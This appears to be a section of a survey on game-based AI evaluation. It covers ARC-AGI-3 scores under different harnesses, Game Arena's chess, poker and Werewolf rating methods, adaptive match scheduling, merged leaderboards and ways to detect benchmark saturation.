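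With the harness, the model played TR87 almost perfectly, so it could read the grid and send valid actions. Its score of zero without the harness therefore had another cause, such as a failure to keep track of what it had learned. The foundation also concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games. The two results only partly support this, because the harness worked on one game and failed on the other, and neither was among the three that the researchers had seen.

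### From 0.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness

These are the main results on the semi-private games in the standard harness:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

At launch, models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. If all 55 games had five levels, finishing only the first level of every game at human speed would earn 6.7%. Claude's score would then be equivalent to finishing the first level of about four games at that speed, and its lead over Gemini would be equivalent to less than one such level. Each score came from a single run, so these results can't establish which model was better.

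ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it should turn the container and then pour to copy a pattern. Models also mistook games for well-known ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes finished a first level by luck and then applied a wrong theory to the next.

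ARC Prize changed the test prompt on 1 June. GPT and Gemini models had often replied with only an action, which left them no notes to read on the next turn. The new prompt, announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explicitly invited models to write notes for later turns. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the foundation left their scores unchanged. The early GPT and Gemini scores may therefore be too low compared with later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was probably less affected, since the foundation had seen the problem mainly in the other two families.

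Scores rose quickly in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model to solve a whole game in an official test, and that its full evaluation cost close to $20,000. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test it only at high effort, so a run at maximum effort might have scored differently.

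Some of this progress may have come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and scored about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way.

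Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a worse result on one unusual game could be an isolated case, and that Claude Opus 4.8 had also beaten its successor on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Judging how general the improvement was would require results from many more unfamiliar games.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

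Five days after the result for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI published an explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's much lower score. Like other reasoning models, GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before its visible reply. The standard harness kept the visible replies and the record of moves but discarded the private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and any short notes it had written.

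The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 grids. A long level can take a person about 50 actions, and the harness allowed a model five times as many. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level, including the moves that had revealed its rules, before finishing the level.

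OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning gives the model its earlier private reasoning on later turns. When the history grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote roughly a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning. The new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

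A more powerful harness raised the score much further. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, from a cold start, completed 180 of 183 public levels and scored 96.15% in a harness where it could write and run programs. The same model has therefore scored 13%, 38% and 96% on the same 25 games. The highest score is the weakest evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar games, because anyone who builds a harness can study the public games in advance.

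Harnesses can also affect how efficiently a model plays without helping it finish more levels. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, compared two harnesses for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public games. Continual Harness, which Karten helped develop, encourages the model to save useful programs and improve them as it plays. In the other harness, called Hermes, the model mostly wrote new programs each time:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
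|---|---|---|
| Levels finished | 64 | 70 |
| Average actions, compared with the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.3 times |
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro finished more levels with Hermes but earned less than half the score, because a level that takes 15 times the human number of actions earns less than half a percent. Hermes also had a looser limit on actions. Under the foundation's cut-off of five times the human baseline, many of the levels finished with Hermes would not have counted.

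### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it in the standard harness and in one called the Provider Adapter, which used retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize gives these scores and costs (rounded to the nearest $100) for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
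|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. Even with no private reasoning, the model scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. The widely quoted 99.9% is the highest of six similar scores, and it did not come from the highest effort setting. Each score comes from a single run, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

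In the standard harness, the model generally did better with more effort, but it did twice as well with no private reasoning as it did at low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept, while at low effort it may have done that thinking privately and then lost it. This would support OpenAI's account of what went wrong in July, but the foundation would have to compare the notes from both runs to confirm it.

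GPT-6 Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game, it recorded its turn number, position and direction as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In others, it developed a shorthand for where the controls were and what order to use them in. These notes probably helped it score 62.7% without access to its earlier reasoning.

The Provider Adapter produced better scores than the standard harness and was also cheaper. Its best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $475 for the best run in the standard harness. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Its testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that. Repeating each run several times to measure the effect of chance would therefore be expensive.

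Models tended either to fail or to play about as efficiently as people once they had understood a game. Before the launch, the foundation had expected them to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. Without a cap, the formula would give a model 400% for a level it completed in half as many actions as the baseline. The cap removes nearly all of that advantage, so the official score can't show whether a later model learns the games even faster.

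### Which score counts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had used a harness with two different settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the table compares results from different tests, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The objection is correct, although the fair comparison still shows a 55-point improvement in eight weeks.

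Like Game Arena's designers, ARC Prize defends its standard harness by saying that it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize also argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve the games. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and says such a system should be able to solve the games with this harness. A model using the harness has to decide what to write down as part of the task. An evaluator can read these notes to see what the model remembered, but cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

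OpenAI argues that the standard harness removes something its models depend on in ordinary use. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so it is hard to see why a comparison with people should require a model to discard its reasoning. The foundation's objection to specially built harnesses is weak here, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge about the games.

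François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, had largely accepted this argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies' models ran with different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs were clear.

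According to the same article, the foundation may have run the standard test of OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, part of the 22-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came from the interface.

The 99.9% score is the better evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn these games, since the model solved them with general features that any customer can use. The 62.7% score better measures progress since GPT-5.6 Sol, because the foundation tested both models on the same games in its standard harness. Neither score shows how the model would do in games with a different format. The foundation called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what models can do but did not call it an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are much simpler than the real world.

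ARC Prize decided to publish labelled results from both harnesses from then on. By 17 November, the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results* included 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. The score listed for GPT-6 comes from the Provider Adapter, so the column can't be read as a continuation of the standard-harness results. The four newer models' scores span 2.5 points, less than the 3.2 points between GPT-6 Astra's best and worst runs with the Provider Adapter. Scores still differ clearly among weaker models. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October.

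## Turning game results into rankings

ARC-AGI-3 compares every model with the same human baseline. When models play each other instead, a win means more against a strong opponent than against a weak one, and some wins are due to luck. Evaluators need to combine thousands of such results into a ranking and estimate how reliable that ranking is. Game Arena's first three contests, chess, poker and Werewolf, each needed a different method.

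### Three contests

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose eleven models from five companies in February 2026. In chess, every pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour, because White has a small advantage. Ten of the models played two-player no-limit hold'em, with 20,000 hands per pair and 900,000 in total. Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. These are the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

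| Model | Chess rating | Poker, BB/100 | Werewolf rating, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1217 to 1428) | −15 (−19 to −11) | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (1205 to 1405) | +5 (0 to 12) | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) |
| o3 | 1009 (928 to 1107) | +30 (22 to 38) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849 to 1018) | +47 (40 to 54) | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701 to 868) | +27 (15 to 39) | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) |
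| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (556 to 725) | −19 (−27 to −10) | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425 to 603) | −95 (−103 to −87) | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163 to 323) | +18 (12 to 24) | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124 to 277) | +13 (6 to 20) | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50 to 211) | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 (−18 to −2) | – |

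Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, partly because it was too cautious. It folded 44% of its hands in the big blind when its opponent raised before any public cards appeared, while GPT-5.2 folded 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in chess but came fourth in both Werewolf and poker.

The intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratings. It does this many times, and each interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting ratings.

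In chess, the intervals of the two Gemini models overlap almost completely, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 28 points over Gemini 3 Flash predicts a score of only 54%. The researchers noticed that the models always played the Sicilian Defence, so they ran a second tournament in which each game started from one of 20 popular openings. This time Gemini 3 Flash finished 10 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while the other nine models kept their order.

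### How the chess ratings work

The chess ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a strength γ, a positive number, and the probability that player i beats player j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with strength γ has a rating of 400 × log₁₀ γ, which makes the model's formula the same as Elo's. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. With these strengths, each player's predicted total score equals their actual total.

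Suppose that A, B and C play 40 games per pair. A beats B 30–10, B beats C 30–10, and A also beats C 30–10, so their totals are 60, 40 and 20 points. One way to find the strengths is to set them all to 1 and update each of them repeatedly:

new γᵢ = (points scored by i) / (sum over opponents j of games played / (γᵢ + γⱼ)).

The first update gives A a strength of 60 / (40/2 + 40/2) = 1.5, B a strength of 1 and C a strength of 0.5. After more updates, the strengths settle at a ratio of about 2.13 to 1 to 0.47. If C's rating is 0, B's is 131 and A's is 263.

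With these ratings, A should score about 27 points against B and 33 against C. The total of 60 is correct, but A scored 30 against each. The model gives each player only one strength, so it must predict a better result for A against the weaker opponent. It also cannot represent a circle of wins like the one among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs.

mage-bench adjusts its ratings after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, and the order makes no difference. It also uses indirect evidence: if A does much better than B against the same opponents, A gets a higher rating even if the two have hardly played each other.

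### Tying the scale to outside strength

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fixed the chess rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 0. Its rating therefore has no interval, and the uncertainty about its strength widens the other models' intervals instead.

When a rating scale sets the weakest model at zero, the other ratings shift if the weakest model changes. o3 had a chess rating of 1009 in the first tournament and 931 in November 2026, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at zero. The drop doesn't mean o3 got worse, because its gap to Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Gemini 3 Flash was 288 points ahead of o3 in the first tournament and 284 points ahead in November.

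Ratings have a more stable meaning when the models also play opponents outside their group whose strength has been estimated separately. Full-strength Stockfish would beat every language model, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the models play several of its weaker skill levels. They then used published estimates of these levels' ratings on the scale of CCRL, which ranks chess programs. If a model scores 60% against a level rated 1500 and 35% against one rated 1700, the Elo formula gives ratings of about 1570 and 1590, so the model's strength is probably near 1580.

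The researchers warn that these estimates are less reliable outside the range of levels they used. A model that loses every game to the weakest level could be slightly or much weaker than that level. CCRL ratings also come from games between programs, so a model rated 1580 on that scale might play better or worse than a human with the same rating.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models at poker against GTO Wizard AI, a fixed, superhuman program that plays close to equilibrium. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. As with StarSkirmish's fixed opponents, an evaluator can add a new model without replaying older games. However, the program doesn't exploit every weakness, so matches between models are still informative.

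### How many hands of poker are enough

The interval for GPT-5.2 gives an idea of how much luck there is in poker. It runs from 40 to 54 BB/100, or 7 either way. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 3.6. The 180,000 hands make up 1,800 blocks of 100, and averaging over n blocks reduces the spread of results by a factor of √n. The results of single blocks must therefore have a spread of roughly

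3.6 × √1,800 ≈ 150 big blinds.

In other words, a model that wins 47 big blinds per 100 hands in the long run could easily lose 100 over the next 100 hands. The same calculation gives the margin of error for other sample sizes:

| Hands | Approximate 95% margin, BB/100 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±94 |
| 3,800 | ±48 |
| 20,000 | ±21 |
| 180,000 | ±7 |
| 8.8 million | ±1 |

These are rough estimates, because they assume that blocks are independent and that every model's results vary as much as GPT-5.2's. The second row corresponds to PokerBattle, an earlier experiment in which each model played about 3,800 hands. Eight of the ten models in Game Arena's tournament finished between −19 and +30, so a margin of ±48 would have made it almost impossible to rank them. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, which is also too few to measure a small difference between them. Reaching a margin of ±1 would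 cost about $3 million, since a 100-hand match later cost Game Arena $35.51 on average.

Game Arena reduces the effect of luck with duplicate deals. The software shuffles the decks for 100 hands in advance, and two models play them twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose a deal gives one seat a pair of aces and the other a pair of kings. If both models win 20 big blinds when they hold the aces, the two results cancel out. If one wins 30 with the aces and the other only 20, the first is 10 ahead, and that lead can't be due to better starting cards.

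Some luck remains, because the models make different choices the second time and each has seen different earlier hands. Plomecka and colleagues, who describe the November 2026 version of Game Arena, found that treating the two halves of each duplicate match as a unit narrowed the intervals of the poker results by about 10%. This modest gain is equivalent to playing about 23% more matches. Softmax also uses duplicate deals in a poker competition for AI programs. It adds Kuhn poker and another small game in which it can calculate a program's exploitability exactly.

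Provost and colleagues use a more powerful correction called AIVAT. It starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. Whenever a card appears, AIVAT compares the new value with the average over all the cards that could have appeared, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. It can do the same for GTO Wizard AI's random choices, because the program's probabilities are available. The corrections average zero, so they don't favour either side, even when the estimated values are poor. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. In a match between two language models, an evaluator could correct for the cards but not for the models' choices, whose probabilities are unknown.

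### Winning chips and winning matches

Ranking poker players by chips can give a different order from ranking them by matches won. Grok 4 came third by chips, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from a few large wins, especially against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. The November version of Game Arena counts only who won each 100-hand match, so a model that often wins a little and occasionally loses a lot would do better on the new leaderboard than on the old one.

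A knockout tournament is less reliable than either measure, because a player with a 65% chance of winning each of three rounds wins the tournament only 27% of the time. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a livestreamed poker tournament for the top eight models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues provided the tournament for the public and based their analysis on the contest in which every model played every other.

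### Ratings for each role in Werewolf

In Werewolf, the eight players are secretly divided into two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. During the day, the survivors talk and vote to expel someone. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

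A model's overall win rate depends partly on which roles it gets. Suppose the village wins 73% of games and two models are equally good. If one is a werewolf in 10% of its games and the other in 40%, the first should win about 68% of its games and the second about 55%. Random assignment evens out the roles over more than 30,000 games, but many benchmarks are far smaller. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf contest in which seven models played 10 matches per pair. Each model played 60 matches, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Foaster also gives separate ratings for each role, which are even less certain because they are based on fewer matches.

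Role ratings are also useful in a large sample, because they can show where a model is weak. In Game Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

To combine the roles, the researchers calculate each model's win rate in each role and set up an imaginary game with three players. Two players each pick a model, aiming for a higher win rate than the other's model in the role picked by the third. The third player aims for the largest possible difference between the two models. The researchers look for a correlated equilibrium, a way of drawing all three choices at random so that no player would gain by switching from the choice it was given. A model's rating is its average advantage in win rate when opponents and roles are drawn this way. Roles that separate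 the models well get more weight than roles in which all models do about equally well.

Such a game may have several equilibria that give different ratings. *Reevaluating open-ended evaluation of large language models*, which introduced the method, compares this to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where left and right are both equilibria and it is unclear which one an evaluator should use. Game Arena uses the equilibrium that spreads the comparisons as widely as possible over models and roles. But the weights still depend on the models' results, so adding a new model could change how much each role counts.

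The complicated method ranked the eight models in the same order as ordinary Elo ratings and a simple count of how many opponents each model beat. The main difference was in precision, as Elo put Gemini 3 Flash only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. The researchers also found no circles in which each model beats the next, a pattern Elo can't represent. But random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles each, so apparent circles in a small benchmark may be due to chance.

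More direct measures of skill were less useful. Every model identified other players' roles with about 65% accuracy, so this measure couldn't rank them. Models often voted with the majority to avoid drawing attention to themselves, so their votes didn't show what they had worked out.

### Making Werewolf fairer

Under the standard rules, the village won too often. The Seer could announce its role at once and the Doctor could protect it every night, which left the werewolves with little chance and made discussion less important. To test changes to the rules, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles in 500 games per version:

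| Version | Changes from the version above | Village wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard rules | 73.4% |
| 2 | Doctors can't protect themselves | 72.4% |
| 3 | Tied votes eliminate nobody; players speak and vote in a fixed order | 60.6% |
| 4 | The order rotates; Doctors can't protect the same player two nights in a row | 56.7% |

The total drop of almost 17 points is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 4 points per version. The cause is less clear. Most of the drop came in version 3, which changed both how ties were handled and the speaking order. Version 4 added the rule aimed most directly at the Seer's strategy, a ban on protecting the same player twice in a row, but the 4-point drop in that version could be chance. The balance may also differ for other models, since only Gemini 3 Pro played these games.

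### Playing more games where the order is uncertain

In the first tournaments, every pair of models played the same number of games, which wasted many of them. The ratings of Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 imply that DeepSeek would score about one point in 2,000 chess games, so 40 games between them add almost no information. The two Gemini models would have needed many more than 40 games to be ranked reliably against each other.

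The November version of Game Arena decides during the contest how many games each pair should play. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far in each game. For every pair, it divides the gap between their ratings by the standard error of the gap, and converts the result into a confidence q that the stronger-looking model really is stronger. If q is at most 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of T games in each seat. Above 0.95, the target falls to

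(1 − x³) × T, where x = 20 × (q − 0.95),

rounded down. For example, with q = 0.98 and T = 100, x is 0.6 and the target is 78. If the pair has played 60 games, the scheduler asks for 18 more. At q = 0.96 the target is still 99, so a brief lucky streak has little effect, and the target can rise again if later results are surprising.

Plomecka and colleagues used this scheduler for 39 models and ten games. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 96% of the maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. The models played 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a 61.7% reduction, at a cost of $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. In two team games, the scheduler mistakenly counted each match as four, which made the reduction look somewhat too large. The reduction in the other eight games was 61.9%. These percentages also depend on the maximum for each pair, which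 the designers chose for practical reasons, and a lower maximum would have made the reduction smaller.

To check whether the ranking suffers, the researchers used a complete chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. They replayed it 200 times, revealing a game's result only when the scheduler selected that game. The scheduler needed 1,462 games on average and always found the same top five as the full tournament. Dividing the same number of games equally among all pairs produced that top five only 55% of the time. But the scheduler was no better at estimating how far apart the models were. Its ratings had a typical error of 36 points, compared with 34 for equal division.

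### One leaderboard for ten games

Plomecka and colleagues also merge the ten games into a single ranking. They count every match as a win, draw or loss and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results. To keep games with many matches from dominating, they weight each match by 1 divided by the number of matches in its game. There were 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, so a poker match counts less than a third as much as a chess match. They set the zero point by fixing the average rating of 15 models from the first release, so new models don't shift the scale.

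These were the leaders on 11 November 2026, with their ranks in six of the games. In Dots and Boxes, players draw lines between dots and score by completing squares. In the Coin Game, pairs of teammates collect coins without talking to each other. In Bargaining, two players divide items without knowing how much the other values them.

| Model | Merged rating | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Dark Hex | Coin Game | Bargaining | Poker |
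|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416 to 432) | 1 | 39 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354 to 368) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349 to 364) | 8 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 3 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306 to 321) | 3 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277 to 290) | 9 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 (272 to 285) | 10 | 4 | 19 | 11 | 7 | – |

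Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played. The poker results are a month older than the others and cover only 28 models, so three of the top four models have no poker rating. Strong play was also expensive. Adjusted for differences between games, Gemini 4 Carbon cost about 28 cents per turn, Gemini 4 Argon 7 cents and GPT-6.1 Sol 2.4 cents.

The top of the ranking doesn't depend much on the method. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, such as averaging each model's ranks, and five of them produced the same top four. The sixth gave equal weight to perfect-information games, hidden-information games and team games, which moved GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra into fourth place. Half of the ten games are board games with perfect information, so the normal method favours models that are good at these. Leaving out any single game didn't change which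 models were in the top four.

### When the games disagree

The merged ratings are much less useful for predicting results in a particular game. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 68 points, which suggests that it should score about 60% in games between the two. The separate ratings for each game predict that it would score 87% in chess and less than 1% in Dots and Boxes.

Two models with nearly the same merged rating can also have opposite strengths. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. In direct matches at checkers, four in a row, Dots and Boxes and the board game Lines of Action, Claude won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. But it lost all eight chess games, lost at poker by 82 matches to 118, and won two, drew 12 and lost eight of the 22 bargaining matches. Someone who needs a model to negotiate would learn more from the bargaining results than from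 the merged ranking.

Plomecka and colleagues try to show such differences with skill profiles. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game depends on six skills, such as planning, spatial reasoning and language, and used these ratings to weight the models' results. Among the top ten models, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on nearly every skill, including spatial reasoning. But it came last at Dots and Boxes, which the researchers had rated among the most spatial games. That result doesn't show in the skill profile, much as it doesn't show in the merged rating.

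The narrow intervals around the merged ratings leave out another source of error, which is how a model's matches are divided between close and lopsided pairings. This division affects the fitted rating because no single rating can match results that differ so much between games. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and added it again, using a scheduler that stopped lopsided pairings sooner than the real one. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, although the published intervals extend only about 8 points either way.

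Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. When Plomecka and colleagues retested eight older models with an updated harness, the models' merged ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The rating of GPT-5.5, which they had not resubmitted, fell by 27 points as new models joined.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more detailed alternative, which first estimates how likely a match is to end early through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then who wins the matches that end normally. It also rates each model on several skills instead of one overall strength, using about 38,000 matches between 57 players in 30 games. This could help explain why Gemini 4 Carbon came last in Dots and Boxes. The model wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have lost because it hit a limit,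 not because it chose bad moves.

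## Recognising saturation and deciding what to do

Every leaderboard has a model in first place, whether or not that model is really better than the next few. An evaluator who keeps a benchmark running therefore has to check regularly whether the order at the top still means anything. Five checks cover the usual causes, but each sign can also have another explanation:

| Check | Sign of saturation | Other possible explanation |
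|---|---|---|
| Distance to the cap | The best score leaves less room than the last improvement took up | The cap is an arbitrary scoring rule |
| Gaps between leaders | The gap between the top models is within its margin of error | Too few games |
| Draws | The leaders draw most of their games | The harness makes models repeat positions |
| Harness changes | A new setting moves scores more than the latest new model did | The old setting was holding models back |
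| Remaining failures | The leaders fail the same tasks, and an expert finds errors in them | The tasks are simply hard |

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. If 3 of 60 tasks are faulty, the best possible score is 95%, and a model at 94% can gain only one more point. To judge how close a benchmark is to saturation, it is useful to compare the points left to gain with the size of the last improvement. On MTG Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 6.8 points more than GPT-5.4 and has only 4.6 points left to gain, so its successor can't improve by as much.

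An evaluator comparing two models should calculate an interval for the gap between their ratings, because the models' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is real. Suppose the ratings are 15 points apart and each has a margin of error of 10 points. The separate intervals overlap, but the margin of error for the gap is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so the gap is just large enough to count as real.

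Harness settings can matter more than the differences between leading models. In August 2026 tests for Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a board-game benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised the model's history sooner, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark may come from the setting. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort.

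Faulty tasks can make scores level off too early. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that rejected correct solutions. In a game benchmark, the fault may lie in the software that runs the game. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit EBR-bench, found such a bug, and Epoch AI fixed it in August. A simple check is to have a strong human player use the same interface to try the tasks that every leading model fails.

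### How common saturation is

Two recent studies measured saturation across many benchmarks, using different definitions. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. They counted a benchmark as saturated once a model reached 80% accuracy. By that standard, 27 were saturated. Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023.

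Benchmarks evidently don't stay hard for long, but the way companies choose them exaggerates the pattern. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Companies presumably add new ones because their current models still fail them. An 80% threshold is also a poor test of whether a benchmark separates models, since models scoring 82% and 91% may differ clearly.

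Akhtar and colleagues instead measured how close together the best models are. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth model by the standard error of that gap, and called the result R. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, labelled "high saturation", and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

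The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so the formula treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on that test and the fifth scores 90%, R is about 0.49 and the index is 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the gap would be almost five standard errors, far too large to be chance.

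Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, although the benchmarks' order changed little. Their count is therefore stronger evidence that the top scores are close together than that the models can't be told apart. The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so five models at 10% could look as saturated as five at 99%.

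Keeping test questions secret, a popular safeguard, made no clear difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could be chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula.

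### Whether head-to-head play prevents saturation

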